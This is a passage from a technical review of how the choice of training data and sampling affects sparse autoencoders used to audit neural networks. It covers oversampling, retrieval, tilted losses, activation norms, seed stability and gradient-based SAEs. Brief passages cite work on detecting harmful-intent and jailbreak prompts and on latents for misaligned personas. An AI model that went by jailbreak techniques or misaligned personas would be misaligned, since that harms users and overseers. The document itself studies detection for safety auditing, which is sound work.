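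A large enough general dictionary can contain safety-relevant latents even if no safety-related text is added to its training data. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI trained an SAE on the GPT-4o base model using only pre-training documents. When they applied it to chat versions of the model, they found latents for personas linked to misaligned behaviour. The SAE had 2.1 million latents, 64 times as many as the SAEs of Kissane and colleagues, and was trained on about 340 times as many tokens.

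There is no agreed way to choose the mix of training data. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes an SAE trained with extra conversations meant to resemble the safety benchmarks used to evaluate it, and says the best composition "remains unclear".

### Adding examples of harmful intent

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a harder test. They tried to detect prompts in which the user intends harm, including prompts with jailbreaks (text meant to get around a model's safeguards) of kinds the detector hadn't seen in training. A linear probe on the raw activations of Gemma 2 9B scored above 0.999 on this unfamiliar data, using the same measure as the biology classifiers, so the activations contained the information needed. Detectors that used the best single latent from Gemma Scope did clearly worse, and training the SAEs further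 on conversations closed only about half the gap.

They also added the probe's training prompts to the SAE's training data, repeating them many times in some runs. This made no significant difference, and neither did resetting some latents to random values so they could learn something new. If a shortage of examples had been the main problem, the repeats should have helped.

There are several possible explanations. The set had only about 4,000 prompts, so it may have made up little of the training mix even with repeats, and Smith and colleagues say their measurements may have been too noisy to detect a small gain. Harmful intent may also be a judgment that combines many features, in which case no amount of oversampling should produce a single latent for it. The dictionaries also lost some of the information. A probe trained on the original SAE's full reconstruction scored 0.048 lower than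 one trained on the raw activations. With the further-trained SAE the gap was 0.039, so training on conversations recovered about a fifth of the loss.

### Retrieving text on a rare subject

Anthropic's approach requires someone to write or generate text on the topic. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, instead search a large corpus for it. They start with a small seed of relevant text, which can be a few thousand tokens, and retrieve similar documents. They then train an existing general SAE further on these documents and call the result a specialized SAE.

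They compared three ways of choosing documents. BM25, an older search method, ranks documents by the words they share with the seed. Dense retrieval uses a neural network to turn each text into a vector and picks the documents whose vectors are most similar to those of the seed, so it can find relevant documents that use different words. The third method, TracIn, first narrows the corpus with one of the other two. It then scores each document $z$ by

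$$\nabla_\theta \ell_\theta(z) \cdot \nabla_\theta \ell_\theta(z')$$

where $z'$ is the seed. The score is high if a small training step on the document would also lower the SAE's loss on the seed.

One experiment used 9,200 tokens from physics papers to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of web text, then trained a Gemma-2B SAE with 16,384 latents on the retrieved text. At a given number of active latents, replacing the model's activations with this SAE's reconstructions harmed predictions on physics papers less than using reconstructions from an SAE given further training on general web text. Dense retrieval worked better than BM25, and adding TracIn improved it slightly. The SAE trained on text retrieved with BM25 did poorly on physics questions written in a different format. So did an SAE trained repeatedly on the original 9,200 tokens, which suggests that it had partly learned the format of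 the papers.

Muhamed and colleagues measured concept recall by listing the ten output tokens that each latent's direction promotes most, and counting a token as covered if it appeared on any latent's list. The SAE trained with dense retrieval covered clearly more of the rare tokens in physics papers than the one trained on general text, and many of these tokens were physics terms. This evidence is indirect, since a latent can promote a word without detecting the concept behind it.

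### Removing gender from a classifier of professions

Muhamed and colleagues then used specialized SAEs to stop a classifier from using gender as a shortcut. They trained the classifier on the small language model Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses, using short professional biographies from the Bias in Bios dataset. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly. When they tested the classifier on equal numbers of men and women in each profession, its accuracy was 24.4% on the worst of the four gender and profession groups.

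The experiment used SHIFT, a method that finds the latents the classifier relies on and switches off those unrelated to the task. This raised worst-group accuracy to 76.0% with general SAEs and to 88.5% with SAEs specialized on 8 million tokens retrieved using only five biographies as the seed. A classifier trained on the balanced data reached 91.9%. The specialized SAEs had 908 active latents on this task, and the general ones had 602.

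Much of this advantage disappears when the classifier is retrained after the removal, which gives 89.5% with specialized SAEs and 89.0% with general ones. The benefit is larger when each SAE keeps only 4,096 of its 32,768 latents. SHIFT then reaches 78.8% with specialized SAEs and 48.6% with general ones, and retraining the classifier raises these figures to 88.5% and 57.1%. This fits the value rule, by which the training sample matters most when capacity is scarce.

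The experiment doesn't show that an auditor could find an unknown shortcut this way. Muhamed and colleagues chose which latents to switch off by ranking them by their effect on how well the classifier could predict gender, so they had to know that gender was the problem. Tests of this kind can also be unreliable for comparing SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* examined a related benchmark score for removing spurious correlations and advises against using it to evaluate SAEs.

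### Weighting examples by the exponential of their loss

Retrieval makes a subject more common in the sample, but within that subject the SAE still favours common features. Muhamed and colleagues therefore tried a loss from *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2020), which gives more weight to examples that the SAE reconstructs badly. For a batch of $N$ examples, it is

$$\tilde L_t(\theta) = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,t\,\ell_\theta(x_i)}\right)$$

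The formula approaches the average loss as the tilt, $t$, goes to zero, and the largest single loss as $t$ goes to infinity (*On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, 2021).

The gradient shows how the weighting works. Differentiating the logarithm puts the sum of exponentials in the denominator, and differentiating each exponential produces a factor $t$ that cancels the $1/t$ in front:

$$\nabla_\theta \tilde L_t(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{e^{\,t\,\ell_\theta(x_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\,t\,\ell_\theta(x_j)}}\;\nabla_\theta \ell_\theta(x_i)$$

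Each example's gradient therefore has a weight proportional to the exponential of its loss, and the weights in a batch add up to 1.

Suppose again that water appears in 1% of the bird auditor's patches, and that the loss is 4 on those patches and 1 on the others. With a tilt of 1, each water patch has about 20 times the weight of a patch without water, and water patches have about 17% of the total weight. With a tilt of 2, their share rises to about 80%. Once the SAE learns a water latent, the loss on these patches falls and so does their weight. As with resampling, the auditor doesn't need to know in advance that water is the problem.

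Like resampling, tilting is biased towards activations with large norms and activations that no dictionary of this kind can reconstruct well. Missing a feature that contributes little to an activation's norm hardly raises the loss, so tilting does little to make the dictionary learn that feature, even if the model's output depends on it.

Muhamed and colleagues used tilts of 500 and one billion. At a tilt of 500, an example whose loss is 0.01 higher than another's gets about 150 times the weight. At one billion, almost all of the gradient comes from the example with the highest loss in each batch.

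They tested the larger value on a tiny language model trained on children's stories, using an SAE with only 64 latents. The tilted loss lowered both the error on rare tokens and the largest error overall, but slightly raised the average error. On physics text, they combined tilting with dense retrieval. Increasing the tilt raised the share of rare tokens among the tokens that the latents covered. They scaled each curve to the SAE's own total, so this result doesn't show that a tilted SAE covers a larger number of rare tokens.

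Tilted training also produced latents that fired on more inputs and that another language model could describe more accurately. Muhamed and colleagues think broader latents are better for detecting rare concepts, while narrower ones are better for changing the model's behaviour. They used the ordinary loss for the Bias in Bios experiment. Tilted training gave worse reconstructions or left many latents inactive when the number of active latents was very high or very low.

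### What the dictionary loses elsewhere

In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) go further and argue for giving up on general dictionaries. They trained SAEs for two Gemma 2 models only on medical questions and answers, about 50 million tokens. These SAEs explained 15–20% more variance than Gemma Scope SAEs and had latents for specific subjects such as infectious mononucleosis. Gemma Scope latents that were active on medical text included ones for the word "often" and for the articles "a" and "an". A linear map also predicted less of the medical SAEs' error, which suggests that they missed fewer medical features.

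Oversampling medical text makes sense for someone who only wants to study medicine. But an audit usually covers more than one subject, and using more latents for medicine leaves fewer for the others.

In Kissane and colleagues' experiment, each SAE did moderately worse on the other kind of text, explaining 74–75% of the variance compared with about 81% on its own kind. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, found much larger losses when they further trained a general SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B on a billion tokens from a single domain. Before this training, the SAE explained 71.9% of the variance on general web text.

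| Domain | Original SAE, domain text | Further-trained SAE, domain text | Further-trained SAE, general text | Original plus residual SAE, domain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN debates | 0.693 | 0.850 | 0.515 | 0.774 |
| Chemistry | 0.571 | 0.837 | 0.448 | 0.716 |
| Russian | 0.455 | 0.829 | 0.517 | 0.725 |

The further-trained SAEs did worse on general text even though they activated more latents there, 66 to 95 on average compared with 50 for the original. These figures don't show which features lost their latents. An auditor who replaced a general dictionary with a specialized one would need to check that separately, for instance by running the same probes on both.

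The last column shows a way to avoid most of this loss. Koriagin and colleagues froze the original SAE and trained a second one, with 1,024 latents, to predict the first one's error on domain text. The final reconstruction is the sum of the two outputs. Because the original latents can't change, new features can't displace old ones. The combined dictionary still explained at least 0.717 of the variance on general text, but it explained less of the variance on domain text than the original SAE did after full further training. With fewer than 100 million training tokens, adding the second SAE could reduce explained variance on general text by up to 31%.

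This method still requires the auditor to name the domain. The seed can be as small as the five biographies Muhamed and colleagues used, but they list the method's dependence on seed quality as a limitation and leave tests of different seeds to future work.

### Latents that describe the added text

A latent learned from added text may describe that text without matching anything the model uses. The risk is probably highest when the sample is narrow and artificial. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) describes an SAE trained entirely on 134,218 safety prompts, half harmful and half harmless. A latent is most valuable when its feature appears in half of the activations, so this even split strongly favours a latent that separates harmful from harmless prompts, but it equally favours a latent for any other difference between the two halves.

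Such differences are easy to introduce by accident. Smith and colleagues took their harmless prompts from the Alpaca dataset, which also supplied many of the harmless prompts for that SAE. One of their best latents for distinguishing harmless from harmful prompts seemed to detect question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions.

In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) try to avoid foreign text altogether by training SAEs on text the model itself generates. They define a "fake feature" as a latent that fires on more than a tenth of randomly generated token sequences. In five of seven models, SAEs trained on the model's own text had fewer fake features than SAEs trained on web text. This test is limited because a latent for a recurring pattern in the added text would not fire on random tokens and so would not count as fake.

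Their other results are mixed. For Pythia-2.8B, two SAEs with different random seeds shared 29% of their latents when trained on text the model generated, and 13–22% when trained on instruction datasets, which were unfamiliar to the model. But in most of the other models they tested, SAEs trained on web text shared more latents across seeds than SAEs trained on the model's own text.

Intervening on the model is a more direct check. When Kissane and colleagues removed their refusal latent, the model refused less. Anthropic's note on biological weapons reports no such intervention, so it is less clear whether the new latents match features that Sonnet uses.

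Training on the model's own text also does little to help dictionaries find rare features. Cho and colleagues gave each model only a start-of-text marker and let it write freely, usually for about 100 million tokens. A behaviour that occurs once in a billion tokens of such text has about a one in ten chance of appearing in a sample that size. To collect enough examples, an auditor would have to prompt the model for that behaviour, which again requires knowing what to look for.

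## Experiments that favour high-norm or diverse activations

An auditor who doesn't know which topic to oversample can instead select activations by their geometry, for instance by preferring those least like the rest. Even without such selection, the training loss gives high-norm activations more influence than low-norm ones.

### What normalising and filtering change

Suppose 1% of activations are 30 times as long as the others, and an SAE reconstructs all of them with the same relative error. Each long activation contributes 900 times as much squared error as an ordinary one, and together the long ones account for about 90% of the total.

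Multiplying the whole dataset by a constant $c$ leaves that share at 90%. The squared errors grow by a factor of $c^2$ and the sparsity penalty by a factor of $c$, so the effect is the same as dividing $\lambda$ by $c$. For a TopK SAE, which has no penalty, the best latent directions stay the same.

Scaling each activation to length one cuts the share to 1%, but it also shrinks everything else in the long activations. Before scaling, leaving out a water component of length 1 adds as much reconstruction error in a long patch as in an ordinary one. After scaling, it adds 900 times less in the long patch. Learning features that occur mainly in very long activations therefore reduces the dictionary's error very little.

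Discarding the long activations cuts their share to zero and leaves the others unchanged. The exact cutoff may not matter much. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median length on the models used to train Qwen Scope, a public set of SAEs. Each cutoff removed about 0.8% of activations in the early and middle layers, so hardly any activations there are between 5 and 20 times the median length.

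### Choosing activations that are far apart

Ghosh and colleagues compared random selection with farthest-point selection, which builds a sample $S$ one activation at a time. At each step, it measures how far every remaining activation is from its nearest neighbour in $S$, and adds the one for which this distance is largest:

$$x_{\text{next}} = \arg\max_{x}\; \min_{s \in S} \lVert x - s \rVert$$

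A dense cluster of similar activations contributes few members to such a sample, while an isolated activation is selected early. The rule also favours long activations. If a candidate $x$ is orthogonal to $s$, their squared distance is $\lVert x \rVert^2 + \lVert s \rVert^2$. When $s$ has length 1, a candidate of length 2 is about 2.2 away, and a candidate of length 1 is only about 1.4 away.

Whether an activation is selected depends on the other activations in the pool, so its inclusion probability has no simple formula, and correcting the sample with inverse-probability weights would be difficult.

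Ghosh and colleagues trained four kinds of SAE (ReLU, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) on Gemma-2-2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B. They kept 1%, 5% or 10% of the activations in each fresh pool of web text, for a total of 5, 25 or 50 million, and compared the resulting SAEs with ones trained on 500 million.

Random selection left the mean norm essentially unchanged. On Gemma-2-2B, farthest-point selection raised it by 28.8% at 5 million activations and by 18.9% at 50 million. The corresponding increases were 33.8% and 16.4% on Qwen3-8B, and 23.7% and 11.9% on Pythia-160M. Squared error adds to the imbalance because, at the same relative error, an activation with a 28.8% larger norm contributes about 66% more to the total.

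The table shows results for one BatchTopK SAE design on Gemma-2-2B, with 16,384 latents and a training target of 80 active latents per activation. Higher is better for the three scores:

- **Loss recovered** is 1 if replacing activations with their reconstructions doesn't harm the model's predictions, and 0 if it does as much harm as replacing them with zeros.
- **Interpretability** measures how well a language model's description of a latent predicts where that latent activates in new text.
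- **Cue removal**, which the benchmark calls spurious correlation removal, measures how well switching off 20 latents stops a classifier from relying on a misleading cue.

| Training activations | Loss recovered | Interpretability | Cue removal | Active latents in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million, random | 0.979 | 0.815 | 0.352 | 79.8 |
| 5 million, farthest-point | 0.951 | 0.819 | 0.243 | 50.9 |
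| 25 million, random | 0.985 | 0.833 | 0.366 | 80.6 |
| 25 million, farthest-point | 0.974 | 0.845 | 0.268 | 55.2 |
| 50 million, random | 0.985 | 0.835 | 0.356 | 79.7 |
| 50 million, farthest-point | 0.979 | 0.853 | 0.285 | 57.6 |
| 500 million | 0.987 | 0.821 | 0.354 | 80.2 |

Farthest-point selection gave higher interpretability scores in 79% of matched comparisons across all models, SAE types and sample sizes. An SAE trained on 50 million activations selected this way scored higher than the SAE trained on 500 million. But the selected activations were less representative, and SAEs trained on them reconstructed activations from ordinary text less faithfully. An auditor who chose between sampling schemes by interpretability score alone would pick the dictionary that describes the model's usual activations less well.

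### Fewer active latents as an alternative explanation

The comparison is harder to interpret because the farthest-point SAEs had far fewer active latents in the test (last column of the table), although the training target was the same. A likely reason is that a BatchTopK SAE learns a fixed activation threshold during training. If it learns this threshold on activations with unusually high norms, fewer latents will reach it on ordinary activations.

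SAEs with fewer active latents tend to score higher on interpretability, whatever their training sample. SAEs trained on 50 million random activations scored 0.835 at about 80 active latents and 0.778 at 160. The farthest-point SAE with a target of 160 had 116 active latents in the test and scored 0.811. Linear interpolation between the two random-sample scores gives about 0.809 at 116 active latents, so nearly all of the farthest-point design's advantage disappears after adjusting for the number of active latents.

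The same calculation for JumpReLU SAEs of the same width predicts 0.790, and the farthest-point SAE scored 0.789. Matryoshka SAEs still scored above the prediction, with 0.855 against 0.843, and 0.856 against 0.826 in a wider dictionary. These are single runs and a straight line is only an approximation, but the results suggest that farthest-point selection improves the latents themselves less than the raw scores imply.

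The lower cue-removal scores don't disappear in this way. At 116 active latents, the farthest-point BatchTopK SAE scored 0.180, against about 0.35 for random selection. For JumpReLU, farthest-point selection scored 0.305 and random selection about 0.36. This difference would matter to the bird auditor, who wants latents that isolate a misleading cue. But the score is noisy. On Pythia-160M, one SAE scored 0.189 after training on 5 million random activations and −0.184 after training on 500 million.

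### How much dictionaries differ by chance

None of these scores shows which features gained or lost a latent. To find out, an auditor could match the latents of two SAEs trained on different samples, but many latents would fail to match even if the samples were the same.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one, once by encoder weights and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For Pythia-160M, two SAEs with about 32,000 latents shared 42% of them. Even with nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in a given SAE had no match in any of the others.

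Some of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity with 86.5% accuracy. The most similar latent in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and responded to short character sequences inside longer words. The latents that activated least often were the least likely to have a match. If an auditor trains one SAE per sampling scheme and finds a rare latent in only one of them, that is therefore little evidence that the sampling scheme caused the difference.

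A fair comparison needs several SAEs per scheme, with different seeds. Let $s_{AA}$ be the average share of latents that two SAEs trained under scheme A have in common, $s_{BB}$ the same for scheme B, and $s_{AB}$ the average share between an SAE from A and one from B. The effect of the scheme beyond chance is then roughly

$$\frac{s_{AA} + s_{BB}}{2} - s_{AB}$$

If these shares are 60%, 50% and 45%, the effect is 10 percentage points, even though 55% of latents have no match across the schemes. For a single feature, the auditor can count how many SAEs trained under each scheme have a latent for it. A count of nine out of ten under one scheme and two out of ten under the other would be good evidence that sampling affects whether SAEs learn the feature.

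Ghosh and colleagues report no such baseline for their strict matches with the 500-million reference. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, the strict match rate rose from 2.2% at 5 million random activations to 28.9% at 50 million. For ReLU SAEs, it rose from 28.4% to 47.3%. A looser test, which only requires the two pairings to agree on a partner, gave 66.6% for BatchTopK even at 5 million, so many latents had a recognisable counterpart long before their directions agreed closely.

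As a rough comparison, Delisle and Tan found that BatchTopK SAEs for Gemma-2-2B shared about 60% of their latents across seeds. But they used a neighbouring layer and a narrower dictionary, compared only decoder directions and left out rarely active latents. The gap between 28.9% and 60% therefore suggests that the smaller sample had an effect of its own, but doesn't show how large it was. Ghosh and colleagues also don't report how many latents the farthest-point SAEs shared with the reference, so their experiment can't show whether favouring long activations replaced more latents than random selection did.

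Starting weights could also distort such comparisons. In two of the three example matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the latent has the same position number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the two SAEs started from the same weights. Such SAEs may end up more alike than independently initialised ones, so an auditor should also vary the seed between schemes.

### Unstable latents in stable subspaces

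In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations with different seeds to measure how much each latent depends on the seed. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in 5% or fewer.

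The share of unstable latents fell early in training and then levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens. The type of SAE mattered more than the amount of training data. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty had under 1% unstable latents, although they explained only 83–86% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK.

Unstable latents activated on 0.18% of tokens on average, and stable ones on 0.44%. They also tended to respond to simpler patterns, such as fragments of words. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of each kind, using four times as many unstable latents to make up for their lower frequency. Removing the unstable ones harmed reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less.

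Although individual unstable latents rarely reappeared, together they occupied much the same region of activation space in every SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with synthetic activations in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in unrelated directions, and another 20 lay in one plane. SAEs with different seeds nearly always recovered the 80. For the 20, they found the plane but divided it differently, and a given latent reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Real unstable latents may arise in the same way, though the synthetic test can't show that all of them do.

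When an auditor finds a latent missing, the dictionary may therefore have divided the region differently rather than lost the feature. Checking whether all the latents span the water direction wouldn't distinguish these cases, because thousands of latents usually span the whole space. A better check is whether a few latents that are active on water patches can together reconstruct the direction.

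High interpretability scores can't replace these checks. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 model with random, untrained weights, few latents were stable across seeds, but many still got high interpretability scores.

### A direction that dominates the loss

Delisle and Tan traced one kind of seed dependence directly to norm. In many language models, a few tokens, often including the first, have enormous values in a few coordinates. These massive activations help make certain tokens attract attention from the rest of the text. In the middle layers of the ten models Delisle and Tan studied, these activations put 70–99.9% of all variance along a single direction, the first principal component.

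A high reconstruction score can then hide large errors. Let $w$ be the share of variance along the dominant direction, and let $F$ be the fraction of variance that an SAE leaves unexplained. Then

$$F_{\text{total}} = w\,F_{\text{dominant}} + (1-w)\,F_{\text{rest}}$$

SAEs reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, so $F_{\text{rest}}$ is about $F_{\text{total}}/(1-w)$. For Qwen-2.5-7B, $w$ is 99.89%. An SAE that explained 99.96% of the total variance left 33% of the variance outside this direction unexplained, and nearly everything an auditor would look for is outside this direction.

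There are also infinitely many ways to reconstruct the dominant direction $v$. One latent can point along it, or two latents can lean to either side:

$$d_{\pm} = \cos\theta\, v \pm \sin\theta\, u, \qquad a\,v = \frac{a}{2\cos\theta}\,(d_+ + d_-)$$

Here $u$ is any direction perpendicular to $v$. The components along $u$ cancel, so the reconstruction is perfect for every choice of $u$, and SAEs with different seeds learn different latents. Removing only one of the two latents leaves an error along $u$ that can be large, which makes these latents look very important. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 latents whose removal did the most harm had no match in a second SAE, compared with about 27 of 50 random latents.

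This seems to contradict Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that stable latents matter more. But latents of this kind make up only about 1% of the dictionary, so they hardly affect an average over randomly chosen latents. They matter when an auditor examines the most important latents first.

An L1 penalty discourages the two-latent solution. At an angle of 60 degrees, each latent needs an activation of $a$, for a total of $2a$, while a single aligned latent needs only $a$. When Delisle and Tan added this penalty to TopK SAEs for GPT-2, the share of the top 50 latents that reappeared across seeds rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in reconstruction. This may partly explain why ReLU SAEs are more stable.

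Their main remedy, which they call a bypass, is to subtract each activation's component along the dominant direction, train the SAE on what remains and add the component back to the reconstruction. The sparsity rule stays the same. The table gives the percentage of latents that reappeared in an SAE trained with a different seed.

| Model | Variance along the dominant direction | Top 50, standard | Top 50, bypass | All latents, standard | All latents, bypass |
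|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 5.5% | 73.0% | 46.6% | 44.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 6.0% | 92.0% | 62.9% | 58.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 39.5% | 94.5% | 66.2% | 68.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 6.0% | 99.5% | 47.8% | 61.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 87.0% | 93.5% | 58.1% | 62.1% |

Except in Qwen-2.5-7B, the bypass changed the stability of the whole dictionary by only a few percentage points. It mainly changed which latents ranked as important. Delisle and Tan got similar results without retraining, by excluding from the ranking the latents that partly align with the dominant direction.

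The dominant direction also takes up capacity. On the GPT-2 tokens with the largest activation norms, about 1.4% of the total, about 63 of a standard SAE's 64 active latents were partly aligned with this direction. In Qwen-2.5-7B, about 27 of the 64 were partly aligned with it even on ordinary tokens. The bypass reduced the error in the remaining directions by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B, compared with less than 5% in the other models.

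Many SAE trainers drop the first token, but this doesn't always stop a single direction from dominating the variance. In Llama-3.1-8B it reduced the dominant direction's share of variance from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share was still 99.7%.

The direction also affects models' predictions, so an auditor can't ignore it. When Delisle and Tan fixed its value at the average in Qwen-2.5-7B, the model's prediction loss rose from 2.58 to 8.44. Using the average for each token position instead gave a loss of 4.44, so in this model the direction carries more than positional information. In GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, position averages restored almost all of the original performance. A bypassed SAE is unlikely to learn a latent for this direction, so an auditor has to study it separately.

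### Long background patches in vision models

Vision transformers, image models that process a photograph as a grid of patches, have a similar problem. Delisle and Tan describe work by Darcet and colleagues, who found that these models produce activations with very high norms at some background patches and reuse those patches for internal computation. Darcet and colleagues added extra tokens called registers, which give the model another place to store intermediate results. Jiang and colleagues later found a way to add registers to a trained model without retraining it.

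Delisle and Tan tested the vision model DINOv2-base, in which 96.2% of the variance in patch activations lay along one direction. Their SAEs left only 1.3% of the total variance unexplained, but they left 34.3% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. The bypass lowered the second figure only slightly, to 33.3%. With registers, the dominant direction's share of the variance fell to about 4%, and the two error figures were nearly equal.

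If the bird auditor's classifier is a vision transformer with such patches, a norm filter would remove activations from the background, where the shortcut is. The effect on ordinary water patches would probably be small. If the filter removed 2% of all patches, all of them background, and background made up half of each image, the SAE would lose about 4% of its background patches. A water feature that also appears in the other 96% would be almost as useful to the dictionary as before.

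The greater risk is losing information that the model stores only in the long patches. If it records something about the whole scene in them, such as "this photograph shows a lake", a filtered sample could contain no trace of that feature. Keeping the patches without correction might not help much either, since the dominant direction could use up most of their active latents.

Delisle and Tan didn't test whether these patches carry information about the background. The auditor could test this by training a linear probe to predict land or water from the discarded patches alone. If the probe succeeds, the auditor should keep those patches and handle their length another way. The auditor could then edit the scene information in them and see whether the classifier's answer changes.

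## Experiments that weight by effect on the output

An activation's length and its distance from other activations don't show how much the model uses it. Weighting errors by how much they change the model's output is more direct. An SAE trained this way should give latents to whatever changes the bird classifier's answer, including the background.

### Equal errors with unequal effects

The ordinary loss penalizes all errors of the same length equally. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, tested whether such errors also affect a language model's output equally, by adding random vectors to models' activations and measuring how much the prediction loss changed. A vector's length was only weakly correlated with the change, and the effect could vary by up to three orders of magnitude depending on the vector's direction. The gradient of the prediction loss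 predicted the change much better than length did, especially for small vectors in later layers.

In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) found a case where this takes up some of an SAE's capacity. Layer 10 of GPT-2 small has a dominant direction of the kind Delisle and Tan studied, with huge values at the first token. To test whether the direction matters at later tokens, Braun and colleagues replaced its value there with the value from another text. This changed the model's output less than the same swap along any of the other 29 leading principal components. Yet an ordinary SAE had a cluster of 593 latents, about 2% of its live latents, pointing partly away from this direction, while an SAE trained to preserve the output had two latents in the same region.

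Many ordinary latents still appear to affect the output. In preliminary experiments on a four-layer language model, Anthropic switched latents off or doubled their values, and the model responded much more than chance would predict.

### Attribution dictionary learning

Attribution is a quick estimate of how much a latent contributes to an output $F$, such as the loss or the score for one class. If a latent has activation value $z_i$ and direction $d_i$, its attribution is

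$$A_i = z_i\,\big(d_i \cdot \nabla_x F\big)$$

Switching the latent off changes the activation by $-z_i d_i$, so it changes $F$ by about $-A_i$. If $F$ is the loss, $z_i$ is 2 and the gradient along $d_i$ is −0.3, the attribution is −0.6, and removing the latent should raise the loss by about 0.6. One backward pass through the model gives $\nabla_x F$, which is enough to compute every latent's attribution.

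In 2024, Anthropic proposed using attribution in training, in a scheme called attribution dictionary learning. It adds two terms to the usual loss:

$$\ell(x) + \alpha \sum_i \big|z_i\,(d_i \cdot \nabla_x L)\big| + \beta\,\big|(x - \hat x)\cdot \nabla_x L\big|$$

The first new term penalises attributions, so only a few latents should account for the effect on the model's loss $L$. The second is the first section's penalty on errors along the gradient.

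The two terms pull in opposite directions on whether a relevant feature gets a latent. Take a feature of size $a$ with a gradient $g$ along its direction, and suppose the SAE either reconstructs it perfectly or leaves it out. Leaving it out costs $a^2 + \beta a|g|$, while representing it costs $\lambda a + \alpha a |g|$. The benefit of a latent is the difference:

$$a^2 - \lambda a + (\beta - \alpha)\,a\,|g|$$

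Relevance therefore helps the feature only if $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ were larger, the SAE would be more likely to drop a feature the more it affected the output.

The second term can also fail to penalize omissions, because it adds up the effects of everything the SAE leaves out before taking the absolute value. If the SAE omits one feature that raises the loss by 0.5 and another that lowers it by 0.5, the penalty is zero.

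Anthropic tried the scheme briefly on a one-layer language model. The latents seemed about as good as ordinary ones, and the team didn't consider the trial conclusive. A one-layer model is also a weak test, because relevance depends on the computation that follows the activations, and a one-layer model has little of it.

### Gradient SAEs

Olmo and colleagues found that putting gradients into the SAE's loss tended to be unstable and expensive. Their gradient SAE instead changes how a TopK SAE chooses its active latents. Rather than the $k$ latents with the largest values $z_i$, it keeps those with the largest scores

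$$z_i\,\big(1 + \beta\,|d_i \cdot \nabla_x L|\big)$$

but still uses the original $z_i$ to reconstruct the activation, and the loss is still the plain reconstruction error. Only latents that are selected receive updates, so training favours directions that affect the output. In the main tests $\beta$ was 100,000, which sounds extreme, but the gradients along latent directions averaged only about 0.00002 to 0.00003. A latent with a typical gradient therefore has its value multiplied by 3 to 4 in the ranking, and it loses its place to a latent without any effect only if that one is at least three times as active.

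Olmo and colleagues trained SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 small with about 14 million tokens. The gradient SAEs reconstructed activations about as accurately as TopK SAEs, and their reconstructions harmed the model's predictions slightly less. With 32 active latents, 34% of the gradient SAE's latents were dead, compared with 43% for TopK and 29% for an SAE trained end to end (described below). A latent counted as dead if it didn't activate for five batches in a row, so some may just activate rarely.

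Olmo and colleagues also tested steering. For each latent, they identified the tokens its direction most promotes, added a vector along that direction to activations from arbitrary texts, and measured how much more likely those tokens became. The average increase was more than five times as large for gradient SAEs as for TopK SAEs, with less effect on other tokens. The most effective latents of both kinds were about equally strong, but gradient SAEs had fewer latents that did almost nothing, which raised their average.

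One would expect this result if latents had gone to relevant features instead of irrelevant ones. But the latents could also represent the same features with slightly different directions, and the experiment doesn't compare the two dictionaries feature by feature. The test also gives higher scores to latents that promote particular words, so a feature that affects the output through several later steps, such as the topic of a document, could score poorly.

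Gradient SAEs are also harder to apply to new text. The gradient of the loss depends on the actual next token, so the set of active latents does too. The user therefore has to supply the correct continuation and run part of the model forwards and backwards.

### End-to-end SAEs

Braun and colleagues drop the reconstruction error altogether. They replace the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, run the rest of the model and compare the resulting output probabilities with the original ones. The loss is

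$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat y, y) + \phi\,\lVert z \rVert_1$$

where $y$ and $\hat y$ are the two output distributions, $\phi$ sets the sparsity penalty and KL divergence measures how far apart the distributions are. The model's own weights stay fixed.

With the same number of active latents, these end-to-end SAEs increased GPT-2 small's prediction loss less than 45% as much as ordinary SAEs did. The table compares three layer 6 SAEs that worsen its predictions by similar amounts.

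| SAE | Active latents | Live latents | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end with later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

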